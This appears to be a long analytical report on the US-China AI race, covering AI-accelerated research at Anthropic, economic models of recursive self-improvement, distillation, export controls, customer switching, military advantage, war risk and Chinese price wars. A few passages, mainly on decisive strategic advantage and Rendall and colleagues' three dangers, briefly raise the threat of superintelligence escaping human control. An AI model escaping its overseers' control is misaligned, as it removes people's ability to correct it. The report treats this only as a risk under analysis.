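### AI that speeds up AI research

A newer mechanism, which does not depend on customers, is that AI models now do part of the research that produces the next model. A developer with a better in-house model may therefore finish the next one sooner and pull further ahead each time. Korinek and Vipra call this an "intelligence feedback loop".

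Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic estimates its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. The estimate appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published to show outsiders what happens inside the company. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Claude investigated how people and AI had divided the work, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share was below 1% in February, and in August Claude did none of the measured work without human involvement.

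One obvious problem is that Claude was grading Claude. Another is that a share of tasks doesn't measure speed. Even if AI did 26% of the work instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would still take people as long as before.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) provides the best evidence on speed. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal test results, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the main findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

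The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the tests are analysed. It falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included, so some of Anthropic's faster progress may have been catching up with rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that results from the public models alone could reflect a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. The case for a lasting change relies on unreleased models.

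Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders therefore can't check much of the argument. If Anthropic is right about the value of what it removed, secrecy is protecting part of its lead.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work to double the overall pace of progress. Progress also comes from more computing for training, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries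 sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate of the present speed-up to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate it at about 12.

Cotra expects better models to speed researchers up further. But by the same reasoning, continued acceleration is hard, because AI has to provide more and more help just to maintain the new pace.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives AI less of the credit. He uses a formula in which progress in software is proportional to

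(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a company's researchers get ten times as much done, the company has good reason to give them ten times as much compute for experiments. The extra labour would then multiply progress by 3.5, and the extra compute would multiply it by 2.8. Once Tadepalli allows for growth in research compute, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below half. On this account, a company needs large amounts of compute to turn a better model into a longer lead.

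Economists have also worked out when the feedback would be strong enough to keep research accelerating without any more staff or chips. The condition in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is

e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1

Here e₁ is the percentage change in the rate of new discoveries when existing algorithms are 1% better, leaving aside any help from AI. It is usually below one because good ideas get harder to find. The other two numbers describe the loop through AI. 1% better algorithms improve AI models by e₃ percent, and 1% better models speed up discovery by e₂ percent. If e₁ were 0.4 and e₃ were 0.5, e₂ would have to exceed 1.2.

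Using Epoch AI's capability index, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each additional point would have to make research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been roughly 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. They published this estimate in September 2026, before METR's assessment, so it may already be too low. Shortages of human judgement, computing or data could still weaken the loop. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version. Models could also become better at AI research without improving as much at the tasks customers pay for.

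Even if research kept accelerating, the leader's advantage in months would not necessarily grow. A follower four months behind that went through the same stages as the leader would get every speed-up four months later, and so would stay four months behind. The difference in ability would grow, because faster progress means a larger gain in the same four months. If scores on some index rose by 15 points a year, a four-month lag would amount to five points, and if they rose by 30, it would amount to ten.

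If only the leader doubles its pace, a five-point lead would grow to 20 points after a year, and the follower would need another 16 months at its own pace to reach the level the leader had by then. The lead therefore grows mainly when rivals can't get the same help. Once a developer releases a model, rivals can use it too, if its terms and their governments allow it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for only six weeks before the company announced it. Keeping a model private for longer would preserve more of the advantage, but the company would give up the sales that pay for the next model.

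### How followers catch up

Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI used it to build the GPT models, and the chatbot boom that followed caught Google by surprise. AI companies shared research fairly freely until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, after which competition made them more secretive. According to Korinek and Vipra, newcomers now have less published work to learn from.

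Know-how also moves when employees change companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI, including its founders, and paid the startup $650 million for a licence. Such moves can spread knowledge to a new competitor, as with Anthropic, or concentrate it in a company that was already large.

Elon Musk's xAI, a rich newcomer, started in March 2023 and had one of the three highest-ranked models only 17 months later. Entry at the frontier has become more expensive since then. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counted 43 model developers on OpenRouter at the start of 2025 and 85 in December, but most of the newcomers published open-weight models. The number of developers with closed models hardly changed.

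Open-weight models limit how long a developer can charge extra for a given level of ability. Any company with enough computing power can download such a model and sell access to it, and by late 2025 more than 20 companies were doing so for some models. This competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of abilities that were state of the art in 2023 had fallen by a factor of about 1,000, but the average price customers paid per unit of text stayed roughly constant because they moved to better models. A developer that stops improving its models therefore soon loses most of its ability to charge extra.

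Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, speeds up copying because the follower needs only examples of the reasoning that the leader discovered through expensive trial and error. DeepSeek showed the advantage in January 2025 with a smaller model trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error. Distillation is less useful for overtaking the leader, since the answers contain only what the stronger model can already do.

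### What slows copying between countries

A Chinese company trying to catch up can read the same published research as an American one, but the United States restricts its access to chips, and American developers try to stop it from distilling their models.

Export controls can slow a follower down in training, in experiments and in serving customers. As a rough estimate, Tadepalli's formula implies that a follower with equally productive researchers but a tenth of the leader's research compute would make discoveries at about 35% of the leader's speed. The follower can make up some of the difference by copying, which is one reason China's lag in ability is so much smaller than its lag in computing. If AI-accelerated research depends as heavily on compute as Tadepalli thinks, the controls will hold Chinese developers back more in the next few years than they have so far.

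Some evidence suggests that US export controls on chips are already hurting Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chinese companies have also smuggled restricted chips and, according to the White House, trained a leading model on them in Thailand.

It is much less clear that the controls have kept China further behind. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with earlier American rules. The final training run cost about $5.6 million in computing, excluding earlier experiments. In the summer of 2026, China's lag was about the same as its average in earlier years, or slightly shorter. Nobody knows how close China would have come with unlimited chips, so the controls could still be working fairly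 well.

American developers can restrict distillation by refusing customers in China, closing suspicious accounts and hiding their models' intermediate reasoning. But distillation spread across many accounts can look like ordinary heavy use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. And nobody can stop a company from distilling an open-weight model it has already downloaded.

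No good test of these limits exists yet. The November 2026 warning of a nine-month lag was a forecast, and it did not separate the effect of these limits from China's other difficulties. Even if the forecast comes true, it would add only a few months to the lag. Those months could matter to an American company like the one in the earlier example, which is still $600 million short of covering its training costs if a rival arrives after four months but has covered them after ten. The delay would help only if American rivals, which export controls do not slow down, did not catch up first.

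### How customers have behaved

Business customers have switched models often. Demirer and colleagues studied usage on OpenRouter and on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In 2025 the most popular model on OpenRouter usually kept its place for only a few months. The ten leading models at the end of the period together had 20% of the market four months earlier, and none existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in the year.

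Some of this turnover is between models from the same company, which makes it less damaging to a leader than it looks. When Anthropic released a new model in its Sonnet series, most of the usage it displaced was of earlier Sonnet models. This suggests that a developer can keep its customers by replacing its own product before a competitor does, although it has to pay for a new model each time.

Companies also try other models more often than they switch to them. The share of firms using several models in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still put more than 90% of their usage on one model. The paper interprets their use of secondary models as trials. A firm that is already testing an alternative can leave more quickly if its main supplier falls behind, so even light use of a second model puts some pressure on that supplier.

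Price has had surprisingly little effect on which models customers use. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet their share of usage on OpenRouter stayed below 30%, growing until August 2025 and then declining. In a 2025 study that also used OpenRouter data, Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models had about 80% of usage, though they cost six times as much on average. Customers often chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored better on the available tests. Nagle and Yue estimated that switching in those cases would have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025 across the whole market. They suggested that switching costs, brand loyalty and a lack of information might explain why customers didn't switch.

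Closed models may also be better, relative to open ones, than public tests show. DeepSeek and Z.ai's models did worse on the US government's unpublished programming test than their public results suggested, and businesses that tried them on their own work may have found the same. If so, customers would be paying some of the premium for quality, and a leader could lose that part as soon as a rival's models improved. Any part that customers pay out of inertia would last longer. The usage data can't show how much of the premium comes from each.

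The samples also have limits. OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its customers probably switch more than most. Azure did not yet sell Anthropic's models during the period, so a firm using Claude elsewhere could appear to rely on a single model. Neither source covers people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, and they may be much slower to switch.

### First entrants in older industries

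The first company to enter a market, or pioneer, often loses its lead. For their 1993 paper *Pioneer Advantage*, Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used historical records to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47% of the pioneers had failed. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, and they still led in only 11% of the categories. Earlier studies had led marketing researchers to believe that pioneers usually kept a large market share, but those studies relied on surveys of companies that were still in business. The surveys left out pioneers that had failed and let some successful latecomers describe themselves as pioneers.

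The companies that led during a market's early growth did much better than the pioneers and entered an average of 13 years later. OpenAI resembles these early leaders more than the pioneers, since other companies sold chatbots long before ChatGPT. Its position may therefore be safer than the pioneers' 47% failure rate suggests. However, most of the categories in the study were consumer goods, whose makers did not have to rebuild the product from scratch every few months to keep up with competitors.

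## What each country could gain from being ahead

Even a lead of a few months can be valuable if a country turns it into a longer-lasting advantage. Feith told a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* (2026) that export controls are supposed to preserve America's "technological, economic, and national-security advantages". A better model helps an intelligence agency much sooner than it helps a factory, and rivals respond differently in each case, though politicians often speak of these advantages as if they were one.

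### Military strength

A better model probably helps soonest in spying and hacking, because both rely on software. An intelligence agency whose model finds an unknown flaw in a rival's network can break in and leave a hidden way back in. That access may last long after the rival has an equally good model. The rival can offset the advantage by using its own models to find and repair flaws, and by keeping its most important systems off the internet.

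Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that such advantages are very short-lived. His example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 soon matched at hacking. Both companies are American, so this is stronger evidence about how quickly a company can lose its lead than about how quickly a country can. China's Kimi K3 still did much worse than the best American models in hacking tests. But a foreign intelligence service may be able to use a public American model, so releasing one can give away some of the country's advantage.

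In military planning, slow approval can cancel out a lead. According to Graylin, the US military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work. He cites reports that it planned recent operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was 20 months old. He thinks Chinese agencies face far fewer delays. What matters is the lead in the field:

field lead = L + T_rival − T_leader

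where L is how many months earlier the leader has the model, and each T is the number of months that a military takes to put it into service. Suppose the United States is six months ahead but needs 12 months for approval, while China needs four. The field lead is then 6 + 4 − 12 = −2, so China has a comparable model in service two months earlier. Halving the American approval time would help as much as doubling the lead to 12 months.

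Autonomous weapons also require factories. Good software for controlling a swarm of drones is of little use without the drones, and a rival with somewhat worse software can build more of them. China had about 2.03 million factory robots in operation in 2024, compared with 394,000 in the United States, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* by the Washington think tank CSIS. This suggests that China could expand production quickly, although having robots that weld cars doesn't automatically make a country good at building weapons.

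### Suppliers, standards and political values

A country can also gain power over others that depend on its companies. The United States can withhold Nvidia's chips, and three American companies have more than half of the global cloud computing market. This dependence takes years to build, so a few months' lead in models adds little to it. Using this power also encourages customers to find another supplier.

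Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese suppliers had nearly 41% by 2025, according to Chan's (2026) testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Huawei has also made its newest chips more compatible with Nvidia's CUDA, so developers can switch to them more easily. Chinese factories still struggle to make enough advanced chips. Chan concludes that US export controls slow China down now but may speed up its chip industry in the longer run.

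China's influence as a supplier comes mainly from open-weight models. Graylin reports that developers have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 models from them. The American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Open-weight models give China less leverage than chips give the United States, because Alibaba can't withdraw downloaded copies. It could stop publishing new versions, but users would have time to move to another model.

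Open models may also give Chinese companies data for building better industrial systems. *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes how these models make AI cheap to use in factories, logistics and robots, which then produce data from the physical world. American developers could offset some of this advantage by publishing strong open models of their own.

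Widely used models can also spread political values, because developers influence which subjects a model will discuss and how it describes them. Chinese rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a user abroad may get an answer about Taiwan that favors the Chinese government's position. American developers make their own choices about what their models will say. A better or cheaper model spreads its developer's choices further, but users of open models can change them. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Most users won't modify a model themselves, though it is unclear how much a chatbot's answers change their politics.

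Some people expect far larger political effects. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that democracies might turn superiority in AI into a lasting advantage, which in an optimistic scenario could lead to an "eternal 1991". Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors warn that a state with a monopoly on very advanced AI could use surveillance to keep a totalitarian regime in power. Both outcomes would require a much more durable lead than either country has today.

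### Could a lead become permanent?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. People who expect one usually think it would come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or from superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any person. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements of this view. One is from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. At least five things would have to be true for a country to gain such an advantage.

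AI has to take over most AI research, so that human researchers no longer limit how fast the research goes. This is already partly happening at Anthropic, although people are still involved.

The leader then has to advance faster than rivals can copy it. Graylin objects that AI development has no end point and that any form of AGI would keep changing while competitors reproduced it. He points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He also says that China's lag has shrunk to two or three months despite export controls, although the best measurements from the summer of 2026 put it at four to eight months.

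A country that leads in AI could dominate even if the race has no finish line, as long as the difference in ability became large enough. When progress accelerates, the same lag in months means a larger difference. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a prominent critic of the idea of an AI race, accepts that AI might at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

The better objection is that followers can copy a leader's models quickly, but most of the evidence for this comes from models that companies have put on sale. Followers can't distil a model that its developer keeps private. They might still steal it, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, is among those who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

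Better AI also has to produce weapons or defences that work against a nuclear power. The possibilities that Amadori and colleagues list include cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, and missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. Such a defence would have to be extraordinarily reliable. If a country can launch 200 warheads and the defence has a 99% chance of stopping each one independently, the chance of stopping them all is

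0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

To have a 90% chance of stopping every warhead, the defence would need to stop each one with a probability of about 99.95%. The political scientist James Fearon argues that rivals could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. But the factories would take time to build, and the rival could use that time to catch up or hide more missiles.

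The leader must also be willing to use its advantage, or at least to make a believable threat. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet bomb programme, although it had few bombs at first. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt this plan because it assumes that China would not attack before that point and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences.

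The leader also has to keep control of its own AI. Amadori and colleagues explain that this is the point on which people who expect one country to dominate disagree with those who expect superintelligence to escape human control. If it does escape, being first doesn't help the country that built it.

If each of these five conditions has a 70% chance of holding, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the chance of a decisive strategic advantage is about 17%. At 90% each, it is about 59%. The current evidence doesn't justify precise numbers, but it supports the first condition much better than the others. I would not dismiss even a small chance of one country dominating the rest, but justifying a policy that treats this as the expected result would take stronger evidence.

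### Economic growth and the spread of technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that a country gains more power from using a new technology throughout its economy than from inventing it first. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which have many uses but spread slowly because businesses have to reorganise their work and need many people who can adapt the technology to each job. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) applies Ding's argument to AI.

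His historical cases compare countries that invented or produced new technology with countries that used it widely:

- During the first industrial revolution, Britain's rivals also had excellent scientists. Britain had more people with the practical skills to build machinery and adapt it to different industries.
- In the late 19th century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine-based manufacturing more widely and trained many mechanical engineers. The United States became the leading economic power.
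- In the 1980s, Japan led in semiconductors and consumer electronics. American businesses made wider use of computers and had more software engineers, which is Ding's explanation for why Japan did not overtake the United States, as Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* recounts.

A follower can gain more from AI than the leader if more of its workers use it. Suppose the best model makes each worker who uses it 10% more productive, while a model six months older adds 8%. If 20% of the leader's workers use the best model, its total output rises by 2%. If 40% of the follower's workers use the older one, its output rises by 3.2%. The follower would need only 25% of its workers to use the older model to match the leader's 2% gain.

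A country can also use models that it didn't build. American businesses already benefit from cheap Chinese models, and countries with no frontier developer can buy access to American or Chinese ones. The developer's home country still earns the profits and may get earlier access, but anyone who can buy access to a model can benefit from the growth that comes from using it.

Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his argument mainly concerns economic growth and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. A spy agency, for instance, can benefit from a model that hardly anyone else uses. The argument may also apply less to AI than to earlier technologies, because AI can supply some of the skill needed to use it. If a model can reorganise a company's software by itself, a shortage of engineers will slow adoption less, and having the best model will matter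 more.

### Which country uses AI more?

In 2023 Ding thought that China was much worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. ChinaTalk calls this China's "diffusion deficit". Many commentators now believe the opposite, that China is especially good at putting AI to use. The surveys that CSIS collected support neither view consistently:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI (SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024) | 65% | 83% |
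| Organisations using AI (McKinsey, March 2025) | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
| Working-age people using AI (Microsoft, November 2025) | 26.3% | 15.4% |

China has so many people that even Microsoft's lower percentage implies about 150 million working-age users, compared with 58 million in the United States. The Chinese authorities reported far more, with 602 million users of generative AI by December 2025, or 42.8% of the population, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that the share had passed 50% by June 2026, with the total above 700 million.

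The United States is ahead of China in the use of generative AI by Microsoft's count, but well behind by the official Chinese figure. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) put the American share of working-age adults using it at 31.3% in the first quarter of 2026, which ranked 21st in the world. Microsoft estimates use from activity on its own platforms, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that its coverage is limited in parts of China, so it probably misses many people who use only Chinese apps. The Chinese figure comes from a state-run centre and covers people of all ages.

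Business figures are no easier to compare. Around the end of 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) describes another survey, in which about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work. China's figure of more than 30%, from People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026), covers only manufacturers above a certain size, so comparing it with the 18% for American firms of all sizes would make China look better than it is.

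The number of users also doesn't measure how much they use AI or what they use it for. In the Chinese report, 76% of users asked AI questions, but only 32.5% used it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides. Neither country has a clear overall lead in adoption. China has an advantage in factory robots and the United States has one in cloud computing, which makes it easier for offices to start using AI.

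### Is China running the same race?

The Chinese government's AI goals are mostly about adoption. Its AI Plus (AI+) policy is meant to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education, research and public services. In August 2025, China's cabinet set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) prioritizes robots and other machines that use AI. It also calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls, especially on semiconductors.

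Chan, who works at the Brookings Institution, describes China as competing to make AI models cheaper to run, spread them widely and build them into physical products, while also trying to make its own chips. He says AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, on average about nine times as much per company per year.

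Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further and argues that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that China does not show the secrecy of a nuclear arms race, and that some American technology companies have an interest in exaggerating the threat. The US government has also acted inconsistently by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. On this view, the race towards AGI is mainly between American companies, which are one another's closest rivals.

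Graylin compares the competition to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. He thinks America is chasing the stag, superintelligence, while China collects hares by putting ordinary AI to use. But the comparison assumes, without proving it, that neither country can reach superintelligence alone. Supporters of racing believe one country can, and if they are right, the usual case for cooperating in a stag hunt no longer applies.

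Some Chinese developers do want to build AGI. Chan names DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive calls AGI the company's primary objective. The government's preference for practical uses may also be partly due to shortages of chips and capital, as Chan argues, so it could change if Huawei and its suppliers overcome the chip shortage. Graylin, who sees the Chinese companies mainly as commercial rivals, accepts that the state can direct them when it thinks vital interests are at stake.

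A country's AI capabilities can matter to its rivals even if it has no plan to dominate anyone. A Chinese model built to write software can also help a hacker, whatever Moonshot or DeepSeek intended. American defence planners therefore have reason to follow Chinese progress, even if China has not joined a race to superintelligence. If the Chinese government did decide to join one, it would probably concentrate scarce chips in a few developers and stop them from publishing their best models. Many Chinese companies still compete for chips and publish their weights.

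### How a race could lead to war

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: the United States might lose, the race might cause a war, or people might lose control of the AI. The race could cause a war even if superintelligence is impossible, because governments only have to believe that a rival might soon get it.

Military AI could make a crisis more dangerous by leaving people less time to decide. A country that expects an attack to destroy its command system might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have promised to keep people in control. But the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called "dead hand", and Rendall and colleagues think a weaker country that is falling behind might be tempted to build something similar.

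Governments may also misjudge who is stronger. They can count missiles with satellites, but they can't measure AI capabilities that way, and public estimates of the gap between the United States and China already disagree widely. A country might also not know that a rival has broken into its military networks. Both sides could then enter a war expecting to win.

The third route is preventive war, in which a country attacks because it expects to be weaker later. In a simplified version of the usual theory, attacking looks worthwhile to its leaders if

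p − s > c / V

where *p* is their chance of winning now, *s* is the share of what is at stake that they expect to keep if they wait, *c* is the cost of war and *V* is the value of everything at stake. Suppose they have a 50% chance of winning and expect to keep 40% by waiting. War then looks worthwhile only if it costs less than 10% of what is at stake. If they think a rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, they might expect to keep only 5%, and war would look worthwhile at up to 45%.

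The harm from a nuclear war would outweigh that, which gives both countries a strong reason to avoid one. Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that either would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might fail to destroy the rival's AI programme. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a cyberattack on data centres would seem much less risky than open war, though the country under attack might retaliate with something worse.

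Taiwan makes this more dangerous because its factories produce a large share of the world's advanced chips. American AI companies depend heavily on those chips, while export controls have cut off much of China's legal supply. If fighting stopped production, the United States would probably lose more of its AI capacity than China would. If the Chinese government feared falling permanently behind, it would therefore have less reason to protect the factories, although a war would still do enormous damage to China's economy.

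Rendall and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of this is, and a war over Taiwan would be possible even without AI. Their argument is more convincing about the direction of the risk than about its size. When President Trump declares "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", he gives Chinese leaders reason to expect that they will keep very little if they come second. They might respond by starting to race, which American politicians say China is already doing.

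## How competition works inside China's AI industry

China has about 5,100 AI companies, which compete for customers, staff and chips. In 2017 the Chinese government set out to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American politicians often talk about China as a single competitor following that plan. In *Forged in a Knife Fight*, Lin (2026) argues that rivalry between the companies has driven China's progress as much as the government has. Lin, a former CIA analyst, thinks American policy pays too much attention to what Beijing orders and too little to what Chinese companies do to survive.

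Chinese commentators call the rivalry *neijuan*, or involution, which means competition so intense that it destroys profits without matching gains.

### Central plans and provincial money

The central government sets goals, writes the rules and decides which foreign deals may go ahead. It has much less control over who builds models and what they charge.

Much of the public money comes from the provinces. More than 30 provincial governments fund AI companies in the hope of producing the next DeepSeek, according to Lin, and some back companies based in other provinces. Anhui's AI plan gives competition with other regions, rather than national security, as the reason for its investments. Local governments also offer data centres cheap land and electricity.

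*The Chinese Antitrust Paradox*, by the law professor Zheng, describes how Chinese provinces have long copied one another's industries, leaving the country with many small producers and low market concentration. A province gains the jobs and taxes from a new factory but bears little of the loss when prices fall elsewhere. If ten provinces each build enough capacity to serve a fifth of the country, together they can supply twice what the country needs. China ended up with far too much capacity in solar panels, batteries and electric cars. In AI the duplication also wastes money, but it lets a founder whom one government turns down try another.

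The interests of the state and the companies differ most clearly over chips. Developers want the best chips they can get, but Beijing has stopped companies from buying some advanced American chips that they could legally import, because it wants them to buy from Huawei. Founders also want to be free to sell their companies to foreigners. Meta bought the Chinese-founded startup Manus for $2 billion in December 2025, and four months later Chinese regulators ordered the companies to undo the deal.

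Companies sometimes persuade the government to change its policies, as when regulators softened their 2023 rules on generative AI after the industry objected. But the government can also punish a company that becomes too independent. After Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators, the government cancelled the $37 billion share listing of Ant Group, the payments company linked to Alibaba, and fined Alibaba $2.75 billion.

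### The price war of May 2024

On 15 May 2024, ByteDance launched its Doubao models for businesses and priced the main one 99.3% below the industry average, according to *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Starts Price War in China's Enterprise LLMs Sector* (Lv, 2024). The models were new, so the figure compares ByteDance's price with what other companies charged, though people often describe it as a 99% price cut.

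Doubao cost 0.8 yuan (about 11 US cents) per million tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. Six days later, Alibaba cut the price of its Qwen-Long model from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan. Baidu responded within four hours by making two of its smaller models free, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek joined the price war the next day (Zheng, 2024, *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*). Tencent made one model free and cut another's input price by almost 88%.

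The large platforms could afford the price cuts because they hoped to earn the money back elsewhere. Caixin Global (2024) explained the cuts as an attempt to win cloud computing customers when state telecoms companies such as China Mobile were gaining market share. Suppose a free model that costs a platform 50 yuan to run persuades a business to buy 1,000 yuan of other cloud services, on which the platform earns 200 yuan. The platform still gains 150 yuan overall. A startup with nothing else to sell would lose 50 yuan by matching the offer.

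Companies could not easily stay out of the price war because customers had little loyalty. Fortune (2024) reported that Doubao, less than a year old, had already overtaken Baidu's older chatbot in monthly users on iPhones.

The companies that the price war drove out are harder to identify. Lin writes that it ruined mid-sized firms and left fewer competitors, but he doesn't name the firms. The best-documented retreat from building models is by 01.AI, which Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, founded in 2023. It soon turned to AI agents for businesses, such as one that reads suppliers' emails and writes purchase orders. Ngai and Leung (2026), in *China isn’t trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, link the change to the difficulty of making money from AI in China, of which low prices were only one part.

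New developers have since entered the market, and some of the most successful are large companies from other industries. Price wars discourage these companies less because they have other income. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026.

### DeepSeek's "permanent" cut

On 23 May 2026 DeepSeek announced that a 75% discount on V4 Pro, its best model, would be permanent. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) lists how competitors responded over the following weeks. Xiaomi cut the price of a MiMo model by 99%, and Tencent cut the price of one of its models by nearly 70%. MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 models, Alibaba offered half off its newest model during a midyear sale, and ByteDance launched a video model at half the price of the standard version.

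DeepSeek's cut lasted less than three months. The table combines prices from Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026) and the Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *闲时最高涨5倍 DeepSeek告别“极致性价比* (2026):

| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Original list price | 24 yuan |
| With the "permanent" discount | 6 yuan |
| From 17 August, off-peak | 13.5 yuan |
| From 17 August, peak hours | 27 yuan |

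V4 Pro now costs more at peak hours than it did before the discount. Peak hours are 9 am to noon and 2 pm to 6 pm in Beijing, which is evening or night in the United States, so American offices mostly pay the lower off-peak price.

DeepSeek said it raised prices "to allocate resources more reasonably", according to Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*. In other words, it was short of computing power. A typical exchange with a reasoning model once used about 10,000 tokens, but by 2026 the average was above 50,000, an executive says in The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026). Low prices attract customers, but a developer may not have enough chips to serve them. The cloud businesses of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu also raised computing prices in 2026, some by more than 30%, according to 经济日报's *一场席卷产业链的供需博弈* (2026).

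Prices have therefore gone both up and down. DeepSeek cut some prices again in September, when it released V4.1 Flash, which needs only a quarter as much fast memory for the text it is processing. Yet despite announced cuts of 75% and 99%, the average price of Chinese models in 2026 was nearly double that of 2025, according to Chinese government institute figures reported in *Chinas KI-Modelle kosten 2026 fast doppelt so viel wie im Vorjahr* (Dobler, 2026). More expensive models such as Kimi K3 may account for part of the rise.

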